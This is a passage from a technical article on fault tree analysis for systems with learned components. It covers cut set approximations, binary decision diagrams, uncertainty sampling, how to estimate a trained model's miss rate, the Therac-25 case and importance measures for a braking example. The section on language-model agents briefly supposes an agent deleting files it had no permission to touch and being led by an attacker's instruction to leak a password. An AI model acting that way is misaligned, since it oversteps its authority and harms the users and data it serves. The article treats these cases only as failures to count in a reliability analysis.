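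With three cut sets the formula has seven terms. With 20 it has more than a million, so in practice nobody evaluates it in full for a large tree. Russell, Atwood and colleagues (1993), in *SAPHIRE Technical Reference Manual*, describe two approximations that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's risk software uses instead. One is the rare-event sum. The other is the minimal cut set upper bound, which treats the cut sets as if they were independent of each other:

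1 − (1 − P₁)(1 − P₂) … (1 − Pₘ)

Here P₁ to Pₘ are the probabilities of the m cut sets. The bound never exceeds one, but the rare-event sum can. The bound is exact if no basic event appears in more than one cut set. The table below compares the three calculations for the braking tree and for a 2-of-3 gate, first with fairly rare inputs and then with common ones.

| Method | Braking tree | 2-of-3 gate, inputs 0.1 | 2-of-3 gate, inputs 0.3 |
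|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.00020098 | 0.028 | 0.216 |
| Minimal cut set upper bound | 0.00020099 | 0.030 | 0.246 |
| Rare-event sum | 0.00020100 | 0.030 | 0.270 |

For the braking tree, the choice between the rare-event sum and the upper bound makes no practical difference. Vesely and colleagues call the sum very accurate for two independent events whose probabilities are below about 0.1. Its accuracy also depends on the number of cut sets. Ruijters and Stoelinga give an example with ten independent cut sets, each with a probability of 0.1, where the sum is 1 but the true probability is 0.65. The upper bound would be exact in this case.

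A small total does not guarantee accuracy either. Suppose an accident occurs if the driver fails to brake, with a probability of 0.01, and at least one of ten common conditions is present, each with a probability of 0.3. Each of the ten cut sets has a probability of 0.003, so the rare-event sum is 0.03, and the upper bound is nearly the same. But at least one of the conditions is present 97% of the time, so the true figure is about 0.0097. Both approximations are about three times too high because every cut set includes the driver's failure to brake. Trees for learned components could easily have this problem, since darkness, rain and glare are much more common than a broken relay. The error is on the cautious side, but it could lead a company to spend money on the wrong part.

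Russell and colleagues point out two more cases in which the upper bound is inaccurate. It can be much too high if the tree contains NOT gates, which make the accident depend partly on something working. It can also be too low when the cut sets are extremely improbable, around 10⁻¹⁵, because the computer rounds 1 − P to exactly 1 and the cut set no longer affects the product. The plain sum is better for probabilities this small.

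### When the list gets too long

Large trees can have too many minimal cut sets to list. A single 10-of-20 gate expands into 184,756 combinations. An AND gate over ten OR gates, each with ten inputs of its own, has ten billion minimal cut sets, although the drawing contains only a hundred basic events.

The SAPHIRE programs reduce the work partly by looking for modules, groups of events that always appear together under the same kind of gate. In the simplified braking tree, C and K could form one. The programs can treat a module as a single event and expand it only at the end. They also let the analyst discard cut sets with a probability below a chosen value or with more than a chosen number of events. Discarding them is usually sensible, as the tree for a container seal in NASA's 2002 handbook shows. *Fault Trees, Decision Trees, And Binary Decision Diagrams* (Jimenez-Roa, Heskes and Stoelinga,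 2021) works through this tree. It has one cut set of two events, with a probability of one in a million, and three cut sets of four events, which together contribute about three in a trillion.

But discarded cut sets can add up. A million of them with a probability of one in ten billion each could contribute as much as one in 10,000, which is half the total for the braking example. Truncation lowers the result and the rare-event sum raises it, so an analyst who uses both cannot tell whether the answer is too high or too low.

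### Binary decision diagrams

A binary decision diagram avoids listing the minimal cut sets by representing the tree as a series of yes-or-no questions about the basic events. Each answer leads either to another question or to a result stating whether the top event occurs. The construction uses Shannon expansion, which splits any Boolean expression into the case where a chosen event occurs and the case where it does not.

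For the braking tree, the natural event to start with is the one that caused the trouble. If B occurs, (C + K + B) · (D + B) becomes 1, meaning that the accident is certain. If B does not occur, the expression shrinks to (C + K) · D. The probability of the accident is therefore

P(T) = P(B) × 1 + (1 − P(B)) × P((C + K) · D)

The analyst then splits the remaining expression in the same way, on D, then C, then K:

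```
Do the brakes fail?  (B)
|-- yes: accident
|-- no:  Does the driver fail to brake?  (D)
         |-- no:  no accident
         |-- yes: Does the model miss the pedestrian?  (C)
                  |-- yes: accident
                  |-- no:  Does the controller send no command?  (K)
                           |-- yes: accident
                           |-- no:  no accident
```

To calculate the probability, the analyst works up from the bottom of the diagram. At K, the probability is 0.0001. At C, it is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0001 = 0.010099. At D, it is 0.01 × 0.010099 = 0.00010099. At B, it is 0.0001 + 0.9999 × 0.00010099 = 0.00020098, which matches the exact result from inclusion-exclusion. The calculation needs no correction for overlaps because each encounter follows exactly one path through the diagram. B appears only once on each path, so it is not counted twice.

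The "yes" answers on the three paths to an accident give the minimal cut sets {B}, {C, D} and {D, K}. In other diagrams, some paths give cut sets with superfluous events, which a program must remove in a further step.

When different paths lead to the same remaining question, the diagram can include that question just once, which keeps large diagrams manageable. The tree with ten billion cut sets needs a diagram of only a hundred questions. Analysts could also calculate that tree's probability gate by gate, because no event in it repeats, but this would no longer work if two of its branches shared a power supply. The diagram would still give an exact answer, even if the events were not rare.

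How much a diagram shrinks depends on the order of the questions. Asking about C, D, K and B in that order would take five questions for the braking tree instead of four. For trees with hundreds of events, the order can determine whether the calculation fits in a computer's memory. Jimenez-Roa and colleagues note that finding the best order is an NP-hard problem. No efficient general method is known for such problems, so programs rely on rules of thumb.

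In *Binary Decision Diagrams for Fault Tree Analysis*, Sinnamon (1996) judged that further refinement of the older methods, top-down and bottom-up substitution, was unlikely to make them vastly more capable, and saw more promise in binary decision diagrams. Stamatelatos and colleagues added these diagrams to the NASA handbook as a method for trees that analysts had previously solved only through cut sets.

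Basgöze, Volk and colleagues (2022), in *BDDs Strike Back*, tested how well the diagrams work on large trees. They ran their own program and two others on 215 fault trees, the largest with 1,567 basic events, and limited each calculation to five minutes and 30 gigabytes of memory. The largest diagrams the programs could handle had more than a million nodes. One of the other programs, SCRAM, produced smaller diagrams than theirs, less than a tenth the size for some large trees. They attribute most of the difference to SCRAM's order of questions. When they used that order in their own program, its diagrams shrank but were still larger than SCRAM's.

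All three programs calculated the accident probability much faster than they listed the minimal cut sets. Analysts of large trees can therefore get an exact probability from the diagram even if they cannot list every minimal cut set. They still need at least the most probable cut sets, because an engineer cannot tell from the probability alone which combination of failures to prevent.

### Carrying the uncertainty through

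The exact answer for the braking tree, 0.00020098, has five significant figures, but nobody knows the miss rate of a camera model that precisely. Analysts therefore give each uncertain input a range of possible values and calculate the range of results. The usual technique is Monte Carlo sampling, in which a computer draws a random value for every input, calculates the probability of the top event, and repeats this thousands of times.

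Suppose the analyst's middle estimate for C is still 0.01, but with a 5% chance that the true value is above 0.05 and a 5% chance that it is below 0.002. For D, the corresponding limits are 0.03 and 0.0033. A lognormal distribution, the default in SAPHIRE, fits such estimates because it places the two limits an equal factor, rather than an equal distance, from the middle estimate. To keep the example simple, B and K stay at 0.0001. One random draw might give C = 0.03 and D = 0.02, for an accident probability of 7.0 in 10,000. The next might give C = 0.004 and D = 0.008, for 1.3 in 10,000. After enough draws, the results stabilize at the values below.

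| Result | Accidents per 10,000 encounters |
|---|---|
| 5th percentile | 1.1 |
| Median | 2.0 |
| Mean | 3.0 |
| 95th percentile | 8.0 |

The mean is one and a half times the single figure of 2.01 because high draws raise the average more than low draws lower it. At five times its median, C rises by 0.04, but at a fifth of its median it falls by only 0.008. If 0.01 were the analyst's mean for C and D instead of the median, the mean result would be 2.01, with a 5th percentile of 1.1 and a 95th of 4.5. A table of input probabilities should therefore state whether its values are means or medians. SAPHIRE treats the entered value as the mean.

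A single figure also doesn't show how likely a design is to miss its target. Suppose a safety authority allows at most 5 accidents in 10,000 encounters. At 2.01, the car appears to meet the limit comfortably, but in the first version of the example, about one draw in eight exceeds it. The authority might still approve the car, but it would have good reason to ask for better evidence first.

Basic events whose figures come from the same data source must not vary separately. Russell and colleagues let the analyst put such events into one class, and the program then uses the same random value for all of them. Suppose that a car has two identical cameras, that both have to miss the pedestrian, and that one series of tests supplied the miss rate for both. If the tests were too easy, both figures are too low. With a mean miss rate of 0.01 and the spread given above for C, the mean probability that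 both cameras miss is 1 in 10,000 with separate draws but 2.6 in 10,000 with shared draws, even if the cameras' misses in any one encounter are independent.

Sampling covers only the uncertainty the analyst has entered, so a cause missing from the tree makes even the 95th percentile too low. The spread also shows where better data would help. In the braking example, C accounts for about two-thirds of the variance in the logarithm of C × D, so the analyst would learn more from further tests of the camera model than from further studies of drivers.

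## Giving a trained model a failure probability

The braking example used invented probabilities. To replace them, an analyst would need a different kind of source for almost every basic event.

The probability of brake failure, B, is the easiest to estimate. Workshops and manufacturers keep records of failed brakes, and dividing the number of failures by the number of times drivers braked gives a failure probability per demand. These data predict future failures well as long as the new brakes resemble the old ones and people use them in the same way. For the controller, K, the analyst can add up the failure rates of its electronic parts from published tables, but these leave out mistakes in the program.

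For the driver, D, the analyst can use tables of human error, which list typical probabilities of errors in standard tasks, such as misreading a gauge or skipping a step in a written procedure. The analyst then adjusts these for stress, training and the time available. Much of this work concerned people operating nuclear plants, so applying it to a driver who has stopped watching the road because the car usually brakes by itself takes a lot of guesswork. Where no table fits, experts can give a middle estimate and a range. Their estimates are most useful for parts they have often seen fail and least useful for new technology and rare events, where they have seldom had the chance to find out that they were wrong.

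These methods don't help much with C, the event that the camera model misses a pedestrian. A newly trained model has no field record, and no expert can work out its miss rate by inspecting its millions of numerical values. Engineers therefore estimate the rate by showing the model scenes that they know contain a pedestrian and counting the misses. This estimate can be less reliable than the figure for the brakes, because it depends on how many scenes the testers used and how they chose them.

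### Why aviation gives software no probability

Aircraft engineers faced a similar difficulty with ordinary software and decided not to give it a failure probability. For hardware, they first set a limit on how often a failure may occur, based on how severe its effects would be. A failure that could destroy an airliner may occur at most about once in a billion flight hours, while a minor one in a small aeroplane, such as one that slightly increases the crew's workload, may occur once in a thousand. They then use a fault tree to divide the limit among the parts. They instead assign software a development assurance level, which determines how rigorously its makers must specify, review and test it. The level is more demanding when an error would have worse effects.

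In *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, Pai explains that the industry's software guidelines deliberately avoid failure probabilities and focus on finding and correcting errors during development. Software does not wear out. A program with a mistake fails every time it receives the inputs that trigger the mistake, and an engineer who knows about the mistake should correct it rather than estimate how often the program will fail.

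An aviation fault tree leaves out the probability of software errors, although it is not zero, and the manufacturer relies on rigorous development instead. The manufacturer cannot do the same with a trained model. As Wiesbrock (2026) points out in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, such a model always retains some errors, and engineers cannot correct them as they would correct a program. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) attributes the "significant error rates" of learned components to sensors that see only part of the scene and to the statistical nature of learning. Pai therefore expects aviation rules to require a probability target for a learned component as well as a development level.

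### The Therac-25

An unsupported probability in a fault tree can do more harm than a blank. In March 1983, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) drew a fault tree for the Therac-25, a computer-controlled machine it made to treat cancer patients with radiation. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reports that the tree gave "Computer selects wrong energy" a probability of 10⁻¹¹ and "Computer selects wrong mode" a probability of 4 × 10⁻⁹. AECL justified neither figure. If the first is a probability per treatment, the computer would select the wrong energy once in a hundred billion treatments on average.

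AECL's stated assumptions help explain how it reached such figures. It assumed that extensive testing had reduced the programming errors, and it excluded any that remained. It attributed the computer's other errors to faulty hardware and to random disturbances such as alpha particles, which can corrupt a computer's memory. The box labelled "Computer selects wrong energy" therefore covered only a small part of the possible causes of that error.

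Between June 1985 and January 1987, the eleven Therac-25 radiation therapy machines in use gave massive overdoses in six known accidents, causing deaths and serious injuries. After the second, in Hamilton, Ontario, the manufacturer, AECL, blamed a small switch that reported the position of the machine's turntable. AECL could not reproduce the fault, but it changed the design and told hospitals that the hazard rate had improved "by at least five orders of magnitude". A machine in Yakima, Washington, received the changes in September 1985 and overdosed a patient that December. Three more overdoses followed, and AECL eventually had to correct software errors connected with the accidents in Yakima and in Tyler, Texas. Leveson and Turner think that software probably caused the Hamilton overdose too. They suspect that AECL calculated the improvement by multiplying the failure probability of the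 switch by those of other safeguards, which may have been correct arithmetic but left out the software.

In a second safety analysis, done after the accidents, AECL gave every software event the same "generic failure rate" of one in 10,000 hours, based on how the software had performed so far. *Safety analysis of the Therac-25*, a sidebar to the same article, compares this to giving every kind of failure in a car the same rate. The analysts conceded that their totals depended on the rate they chose for software, but argued that the trees still showed which failures, alone or together, could cause an accident. The sidebar agrees with them. The analysis led to ten hardware changes. The most important were interlocks (devices that block a dangerous action) to back up the software's control of the beam. The case for these interlocks did not depend on the exact rate, because the software could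 cause an overdose by itself.

An older AECL machine, the Therac-20, had the same software error that figured in the Tyler deaths, but its hardware interlocks kept it from injuring anyone. Leveson and Turner conclude that safety is a quality of the whole system, not of the software alone, and they warn against assuming that reused software is safe because it has been used a lot. An accident record shows how often the whole machine hurt somebody, but it is weak evidence of how often the software went wrong. A car maker would repeat the mistake if it moved a camera model from a car with radar to one without radar and used the first car's accident record to estimate C.

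### Adding up the errors

Since a trained model that has stopped learning repeats its answer to a repeated image, the element of chance comes from the road, which determines the image that the model receives next. Pai defines the failure probability of a model accordingly:

P(failure) = sum over all inputs x of Pr(x) × e(x)

Pr(x) is the probability that input x occurs, and e(x) is 1 if the model's answer to x is wrong and 0 if it is right. (For continuous inputs, an integral replaces the sum.) If a model gets only two images wrong, and they make up 1% and 0.5% of its inputs, its failure probability is 1.5%. Pai proves that for a model with two possible answers, this probability equals what machine-learning researchers call the generalization error, provided that each wrong answer counts as one and each right answer as zero. Machine-learning methods for estimating generalization error therefore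 apply here too.

Nobody can list every image a car might encounter, so in practice the analyst groups the encounters and tests the model on each group. The following invented figures would give the value of 0.01 used for C.

| Encounters with a pedestrian | Share of encounters | Miss rate | Contribution to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight | 80% | 0.25% | 0.002 |
| Night, lit street | 15% | 2% | 0.003 |
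| Night, unlit road | 5% | 10% | 0.005 |
| All | 100% | 1% | 0.010 |

Half of the total comes from one encounter in twenty. Suppose the maker sells the same car in a rural district, where half of the encounters happen in daylight, 20% on lit streets and 30% on unlit roads at night. C rises to 0.035. With the other basic events unchanged, the probability of the accident rises from 2.0 to 4.5 in 10,000 encounters. A miss rate is therefore incomplete without the operating conditions it applies to, including which situations can occur and how often each one does.

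Wiesbrock describes two testers who get different results for the same program because they test it on different mixes of animals. The program tells cats from dogs and is right about 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. The first tester uses 900 cats and 100 dogs and measures an accuracy of 94%, while the second uses 100 cats and 900 dogs and measures 86%. With roughly four cats to every three dogs, as in Germany, the true accuracy is 90.7%. Either tester could have found this figure by measuring accuracy separately for cats and dogs and weighting the two results by each animal's share of the population.

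For a car or a train, the weights are much harder to find. Wiesbrock proposes a model of the operating conditions that gives a probability to every relevant feature, such as the weather, the track and the people near it. A computer then draws test cases at random from the model. Features depend on one another (snow is rare in summer), but a full table of these dependencies would be unmanageable. The modeller therefore states only how common each feature is overall and describes the main dependencies as functions, and an algorithm fills in the rest. The method makes the assumptions visible, but a situation that the modeller forgot will still not appear in the test.

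The National Academies object to relying on averages at all. Training tends to reduce the overall error rate by accepting more errors in rare cases, so a good average can hide a condition in which the model is dangerous. They want engineers to verify accuracy in each scenario separately and to demand fewer errors where an error would do more harm. An authority that looked only at the 1% in the table above would not learn that the model misses one in ten pedestrians on an unlit road. An analyst can satisfy both demands by keeping the rows as separate inhibit gates in the tree. The miss rates then come from tests and the shares from traffic data, so a later analyst can correct one without changing the other.

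### Twelve images of a runway sign

Pai gives the most complete worked example of such a figure, starting with a target from a fault tree and ending with requirements for a neural network. The system uses a camera on a taxiing aircraft to detect No Entry signs and warns the crew when the aircraft approaches one. Because the pilots are supposed to see the sign themselves, a missing warning counts as a minor failure. An earlier safety assessment of a similar design allowed 4 failures per 10,000 flights from signs the model missed, then halved that figure because an average flight encounters two such signs. The model and the software around it may therefore miss a sign in at most 2 out of 10,000 taxi operations.

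A network would struggle to achieve that with a single image, but the system can use 12. At 30 knots, the aircraft travels about 46 metres during the three seconds the pilot needs to react, and 20 more while braking. If the camera has to detect signs up to 85 metres away, about 19 metres remain, which the aircraft covers in 1.2 seconds. The system confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least 6 of the 12 images, so it misses the sign if the network fails on 7 or more. A fault tree represents this as a 7-of-12 gate. If the network misses the sign in each image with the same probability p, independently of the other images, the k-of-n formula gives the probability that the system misses the sign.

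(Pai prints the exponent of 1 − p as n − 1 instead of n − i when applying the formula to the sign. It is a misprint, since the general formula just before has it right and the results agree with the correct version. Anyone who used the printed exponent would get about half the true probability.)

A miss rate of about 0.124 per image would just meet the target. Pai requires at most 0.1, which gives a probability of 5.0 in 100,000, a quarter of what the target allows. He also limits the proportion of misses in any set of 12 images to 0.187, the expected proportion plus one standard deviation. Even with independent images, a network with a miss rate of 0.1 would exceed this limit in about one approach out of nine, so the limit is more useful as a warning than as a condition for approval.

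The number of test images comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a measured average is likely to lie from the true one:

number of samples ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

Here ε is the largest error the tester will tolerate in the measured rate, and δ is the accepted probability of a larger one. Pai sets ε to 0.012, half the gap between 0.124 and 0.1, and δ to 0.001. These values require at least 26,393 independent samples from representative conditions. If the network then misses 10% of them, the tester can be confident that its true miss rate is below 11.2%. Halving ε would quadruple the number of samples. The inequality makes no assumption about how the data are distributed, so it may require more samples than other methods.

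The miss rates of 0.124 and 0.1, and the number of samples based on the gap between them, all depend on the assumption that the 12 images are independent. This assumption is false because the images show the same sign within about a second, in the same light and from nearly the same direction. Dirt that covers the sign in one image covers it in all of them. In the extreme case, the network detects the sign in every image or in none, so the probability of missing the sign is 1 in 10. That is 2,000 times the result for independent images and 500 times the target, even though the network still meets the requirement of missing at most 10% of images.

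The real case lies somewhere between the two, but a little dependence is enough to push the failure rate above the target. Suppose that low sun affects 2% of approaches and makes the network miss the sign in 90% of the images from them, while in the other approaches it misses the sign in only 8.4% of images. The overall miss rate per image is still 10%. But the system misses the sign in nearly all of the low-sun approaches, or about 2 in 100 approaches overall, which is a hundred times the permitted figure.

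Pai acknowledges that the images are correlated, not independent. He replies that he uses the formula to set requirements, not to verify them, and that engineers must test the finished component on realistic, correlated images. This defence is partly fair, because one of the requirements is the original limit of 2 in 10,000, and a test of whole approaches would reveal the clustered misses. But he also argues that any component that meets the requirements derived from independent images will meet the target. The low-sun example shows that this does not follow if the requirement is a miss rate per image. The figure of 0.1 can therefore guide the network's training, but it cannot go into the fault tree as evidence that the system misses few signs.

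The same applies to the car, where the probability of C should come from counting missed encounters, not from raising an error rate per image to some power.

### What testing can establish

A tester who sees no failures cannot claim a failure probability of zero. If the true probability is p, the probability of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so after n trials without a failure the tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below 3/n. Three hundred encounters without a miss would support a value of 0.01 for C. With one miss in n trials, the bound rises to about 4.7/n.

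By this rule, 15,000 approaches without a missed sign would support the runway target directly, however dependent the images within an approach are. At the 99.9% confidence that Pai wants for his images, the number rises to about 34,500. That is not much more than his 26,393 samples would require, since independent samples must come from about as many separate approaches. Testing whole approaches would be the better use of effort because it measures the event in the tree.

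The worst failures of an airliner are limited to one in a billion flight hours. To demonstrate that rate, the rule of three requires three billion hours without a failure, which would take a thousand aircraft flying day and night more than 340 years. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) concludes that statistical methods cannot establish such rates for software. Butler and Finelli found that reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the improvement seen as programmers remove errors, also require too much testing. They did not accept the assumption that separately written programs fail independently, because no experiment could confirm it at such low rates. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) also argues that the available methods could not demonstrate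 the reliability demanded of the most critical software.

Confidence grows slowly with failure-free testing. If a tester considers every failure rate equally likely before testing, and the system runs for a thousand hours without a failure, the probability that it will survive another thousand is only one half. To be 99% sure of the next thousand hours, the tester would need 99,000 without a failure. Only strong evidence of another kind, such as a proof that the program meets its specification, can improve on this. A NASA page on such formal methods argues that because a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ is too small to measure, engineers must develop life-critical systems as rigorously as they can.

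For a trained model, which has no such specification, proof is mostly infeasible. The National Academies note that existing proofs of robustness cover only narrow kinds of disturbance and do not scale to large networks. Verification therefore has to rely on testing, which can realistically support a failure probability of one in a hundred or one in ten thousand, but not one in a billion. If the top event has to be rarer than testing can show, other parts of the tree must lower its probability further.

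Testers can learn more from a limited number of trials by concentrating on difficult conditions. The car in the example would need about 60,000 ordinary encounters to meet 3,000 pedestrians on unlit roads at night, but a test team can go straight to those conditions. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* recommends tests of this kind, which add bad weather, corrupted inputs or unusual proportions of cases. The analyst has to weight the results by how often each condition occurs before entering them in a tree, because unweighted results would greatly overstate C. Simulation can easily supply millions of trials, but it measures how often the model misses simulated pedestrians, so the analyst still has to find out how closely these resemble real ones.

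### When the operating conditions drift

A well-measured failure probability can go out of date even if the model doesn't change, because Pr(x) in the definition above can change while e(x) stays fixed. The National Academies give the example of a medical imaging system trained at a university hospital and then used at one with many military veterans or rural patients. Cases that were rare at the first hospital are common at the second, so the error rate rises. They also describe gaps in the training data and differences between simulation and reality, which can make a measured rate wrong from the first day of use.

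Pai therefore treats a miss rate as constant only while the mix of inputs is stable, and asks engineers to consider that period when they state the probability. For the car, this would mean giving C a date and a region as well as a value. Some changes introduce inputs that no test could have included. A model trained before electric scooters became common has had little chance to learn what scooter riders look like, and the old table has no row for them.

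A car can try to detect that it has left its operating conditions and switch the system off, but the detector is often a trained model too and makes errors. Switching off can also increase the risk. Suppose that 1% of encounters happen in snow, which the operating conditions exclude, that the model misses half of the pedestrians there, and that the driver fails to brake in 1% of encounters. If the car leaves the system on, the misses in snow add 0.5 accidents per 10,000 encounters. If the car instead detects 90% of the snowy encounters and switches the system off, the driver is alone in those encounters, and snow adds 0.95 accidents. Switching off reduces the risk only if a driver who has received a warning fails to brake less than half as often as before.

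The National Academies also find that some assumptions behind a learned component, particularly about how well it will recognise novel situations, cannot be checked before deployment. Field data are then needed again, this time to check the test results. This check requires an incident rate, which is calculated from both the number of incidents and the number of miles, hours or encounters in which they occurred.

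Field failures also tend to cluster, which makes a simple count look more certain than it is. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* examines 479 cases in which four companies' test vehicles left autonomous mode on California roads between December 2017 and November 2019. If these events occurred independently, at a rate per mile that changed only gradually, the variance of the monthly counts would roughly equal their mean. The variance was close to the mean for Cruise and Zoox, but twice the mean for Waymo and three times the mean for Pony AI. The uncertainty of Pony AI's trend is therefore about 1.7 times what a calculation assuming independent events gives. Leaving autonomous mode is not a crash, or even necessarily the result of a model error, so the figures show how to treat field data but do not provide a value for C.

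### Agents that vary and change

An agent built on a language model, which plans a task and carries it out with software tools, may complete a task once and fail at the same task the next time. The assumption that the same input always gives the same output therefore doesn't hold. The definition needs only a small change to allow for this, with e(x) becoming the probability, from 0 to 1, that the agent fails on input x instead of a plain yes or no. But a single average now obscures a difference that affects the fault tree.

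Suppose two agents each fail in 10% of runs. The first always fails on the same 10% of tasks, while the second has a 10% chance of failing on each attempt at any task. If a company runs each task five times, the first agent succeeds every time on 90% of tasks, but the second does so on only about 59%. Retrying after a detected failure can help the second agent but not the first. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* recommends reporting how often all of k repeated trials succeed, along with the average. An analyst needs this information to enter "the agent fails twice in a row" in a fault tree, because squaring 0.1 gives the correct probability for the second agent but one that is ten times too low for the first.

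The unit of exposure matters as much for agents as it did for the images of the runway sign. If an agent makes 50 tool calls to finish a task, and each has an independent failure probability of one in a thousand, at least one call fails in about 5% of tasks. The event definition also has to cover the agent's actions as well as its final answer, because an agent can produce a correct report after deleting files it had no permission to touch. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* counts unauthorised actions as failures, and counts an agent as successful if it recognises that it lacks the information to go on and asks a person for help. Most agent failures are harmless and a few are catastrophic, so an overall failure rate is of little use in a tree about one particular accident, and an event such as "the agent deletes the backup" needs its own count.

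Frequent updates are a harder problem, because test results apply only to the configuration tested. A new model, a reworded prompt, an added tool or a changed collection of documents can each alter the agent's behaviour, and *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* recommends that engineers document every such change and retest whatever it affects. Suppose an agent carries out a thousand tasks a day and its supplier updates it every two weeks. Each version completes at most 14,000 tasks, so even a record with no failures supports a failure probability no lower than about 2 in 10,000, and engineers can reach that figure only when the version is about to be replaced. Combining the records of several versions would support a lower figure, but only if the engineers can show that the updates did not change the relevant behaviour.

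The definition of failure probability assumes that inputs occur with stable frequencies, as weather and traffic roughly do. This assumption may not hold for agents that read web pages and messages written by people who want them to fail. An attacker who finds an instruction that makes the agent leak a password will send it repeatedly, so an input that never occurred in a million ordinary tasks can become the most common one within a day. To assign a probability to this leak, the analyst would have to estimate how likely somebody is to find and use such an instruction, which a test on ordinary tasks does not measure.

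## Deciding where to add redundancy

With the figures used so far, the car fails to brake for a pedestrian in 2.01 of 10,000 encounters. To lower this rate, its maker could retrain the camera model, add a second detector, duplicate the brakes or try to keep the driver alert. It probably can't afford all of these, and some might hardly change the result. Analysts use importance measures to compare the options. These measure how much each basic event affects the probability of the top event.

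### Four importance measures

For each basic event, the analyst calculates the accident probability three times: with the event's estimated probability (P), with the event certain (P₁) and with the event impossible (P₀). Russell and colleagues combine the results in four formulas, though they use slightly different names for the last two:

```
Birnbaum importance         P₁ − P₀
Fussell-Vesely importance   (P − P₀) / P
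Risk achievement worth      P₁ / P
Risk reduction worth        P / P₀
```

If the camera model always missed the pedestrian, the accident probability (P₁) would be 101 in 10,000, because the driver would have to do all the braking. If the model never missed, the probability (P₀) would be 1.01 in 10,000. For the brakes, P₁ is 1 and P₀ is again 1.01 in 10,000.

| Event | Birnbaum | Fussell-Vesely | Risk achievement worth | Risk reduction worth |
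|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, the brakes fail | 0.9999 | 0.50 | 4,976 | 1.99 |
| C, the camera model misses the pedestrian | 0.0100 | 0.50 | 50 | 1.99 |
| D, the driver does not brake | 0.0101 | 0.50 | 51 | 2.01 |
| K, the controller sends no command | 0.0099 | 0.005 | 50 | 1.005 |

The risk reduction worth of a component limits what improving it can achieve. A perfect camera model would halve the risk, so further training of the model could never reduce it by more than half. Perfect brakes would also halve the risk, but a perfect controller would lower it by only half a percent. The Fussell-Vesely importance (FV) gives the same information as the share of the accident probability that comes from cut sets containing the event. *Analyzing system changes with importance measure pairs* (Laitonen and Niemelä, 2014) gives the risk reduction worth as 1/(1 − FV).

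Risk achievement worth measures how much the risk rises if a part fails. Without brakes, the risk is about 5,000 times as high, which is a good reason to inspect them regularly and fit a warning light. With a blind camera model it is 50 times as high, so the maker should test every update before sending it to the cars. The controller has the same score as the camera model. Improving it would barely reduce the risk, but it has to stay as reliable as it is now. *Measures of Risk Importance and Their Applications* (Vesely, Davis and colleagues, 1983) recommends using risk reduction worth to choose improvements and risk achievement worth to choose what to maintain and check most carefully.

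If the basic events are independent, a change in one event's probability changes the accident probability by that amount times the event's Birnbaum importance. Lowering C by 0.005 therefore helps about as much as lowering B by 0.00005. Either change would halve that part's failure probability, and the maker can ask its engineers which would be cheaper. An event's Birnbaum importance does not depend on its own probability, so an analyst can calculate it for a learned component before anyone has measured the component's error rate. In the rural district, C was 0.035 instead of 0.01. Multiplying the increase of 0.025 by C's Birnbaum importance of 0.01 gives 2.5 more accidents in 10,000 encounters, which agrees with the earlier total of 4.5.

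Stamatelatos and colleagues report that in many past analyses, fewer than 20% of the basic events contributed more than 90% of the accident probability. The importances also tended to fall into groups that differed by factors of ten or more, so the ranking did not depend on precise data. The ranking may depend on precise data when the system includes a learned component. The earlier uncertainty range for the miss rate was 0.002 to 0.05. Missed pedestrians account for 17% of the risk at the lower end, where the brakes should come first, and 83% at the upper end.

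### The limits of a ranking

Regulators have used importance measures to decide which parts of a nuclear plant need special treatment. *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2000), by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, examines how well this worked and calls the definition of importance "somewhat arbitrary". In some applications, a part counted as highly significant if its Fussell-Vesely importance was above 0.005 and its risk achievement worth above 2, or if either measure passed a much higher threshold. Under that rule, the car's controller narrowly misses the top category, with a Fussell-Vesely importance of 0.0049. It would be in that category if its failure probability were 2% higher, and nobody knows a controller's failure probability to within 2%.

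The committee also warns that a decision may affect a group of parts that each look unimportant alone, and that leaving fires or human errors out of a study distorts every importance value in it. Where possible, the committee prefers to calculate how each option would change the overall risk, which is easy for a tree as small as the braking example.

### A radar, a second brake circuit, or both

The maker first considers adding a radar that misses 2% of pedestrians. The car would brake if either the camera model or the radar detected a pedestrian, so in the tree C becomes C · R, where R is a miss by the radar. If the two miss pedestrians independently, the probability that both miss the same one is 0.01 × 0.02, or 2 in 10,000. Missed detections become 50 times rarer, but the accident probability falls only from 2.01 to 1.03 in 10,000, because the radar doesn't make the brakes less likely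 to fail. Even a radar that never missed anyone would lower it only to 1.01 in 10,000.

The alternative is a second brake circuit that can stop the car by itself. If each circuit fails independently with a probability of 0.0001, both fail together once in a hundred million encounters. The accident probability drops to 1.01 in 10,000, and nearly all the remaining accidents begin with a missed pedestrian.

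| Design | Accidents per 10,000 encounters | Largest remaining cause |
|---|---|---|
| Original car | 2.01 | Brake failure, and a missed pedestrian with an inattentive driver (half each) |
| With radar | 1.03 | Brake failure (97%) |
| With second brake circuit | 1.01 | Missed pedestrian and inattentive driver (99%) |
| With both | 0.03 | Camera and radar both miss, and the driver does not brake (66%) |

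Making both additions lowers the probability to about 3 in a million. Either one alone halves the probability, but together they reduce it by a factor of 67, because each removes the half of the risk that the other leaves. A company that tried only one might wrongly conclude that redundancy was not worthwhile.

Each addition moves the weak point to another part of the system. The controller contributed half a percent of the original risk, but with both additions the unchanged controller contributes a third of what remains. The next step would be to improve the controller or the camera-radar pair rather than waste money on a third brake circuit.

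The redesigned car also illustrates the committee's warning about groups. Each brake circuit now has a Fussell-Vesely importance of 0.3%, so a manager might cut back on inspecting brakes. But if both circuits failed, the risk would rise more than 300,000-fold.

Every likely accident still requires the driver to fail to prevent it. If the maker sold the improved car without a driver, D would be certain and the probability would be 3.0 in 10,000. That is higher than for the original car with a driver, even though the new car has twice as many detectors and brakes.

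All these results assume that failures are independent. Anything that can make the camera and the radar fail together would considerably raise the value in the last row of the table.

### Boeing's steering example

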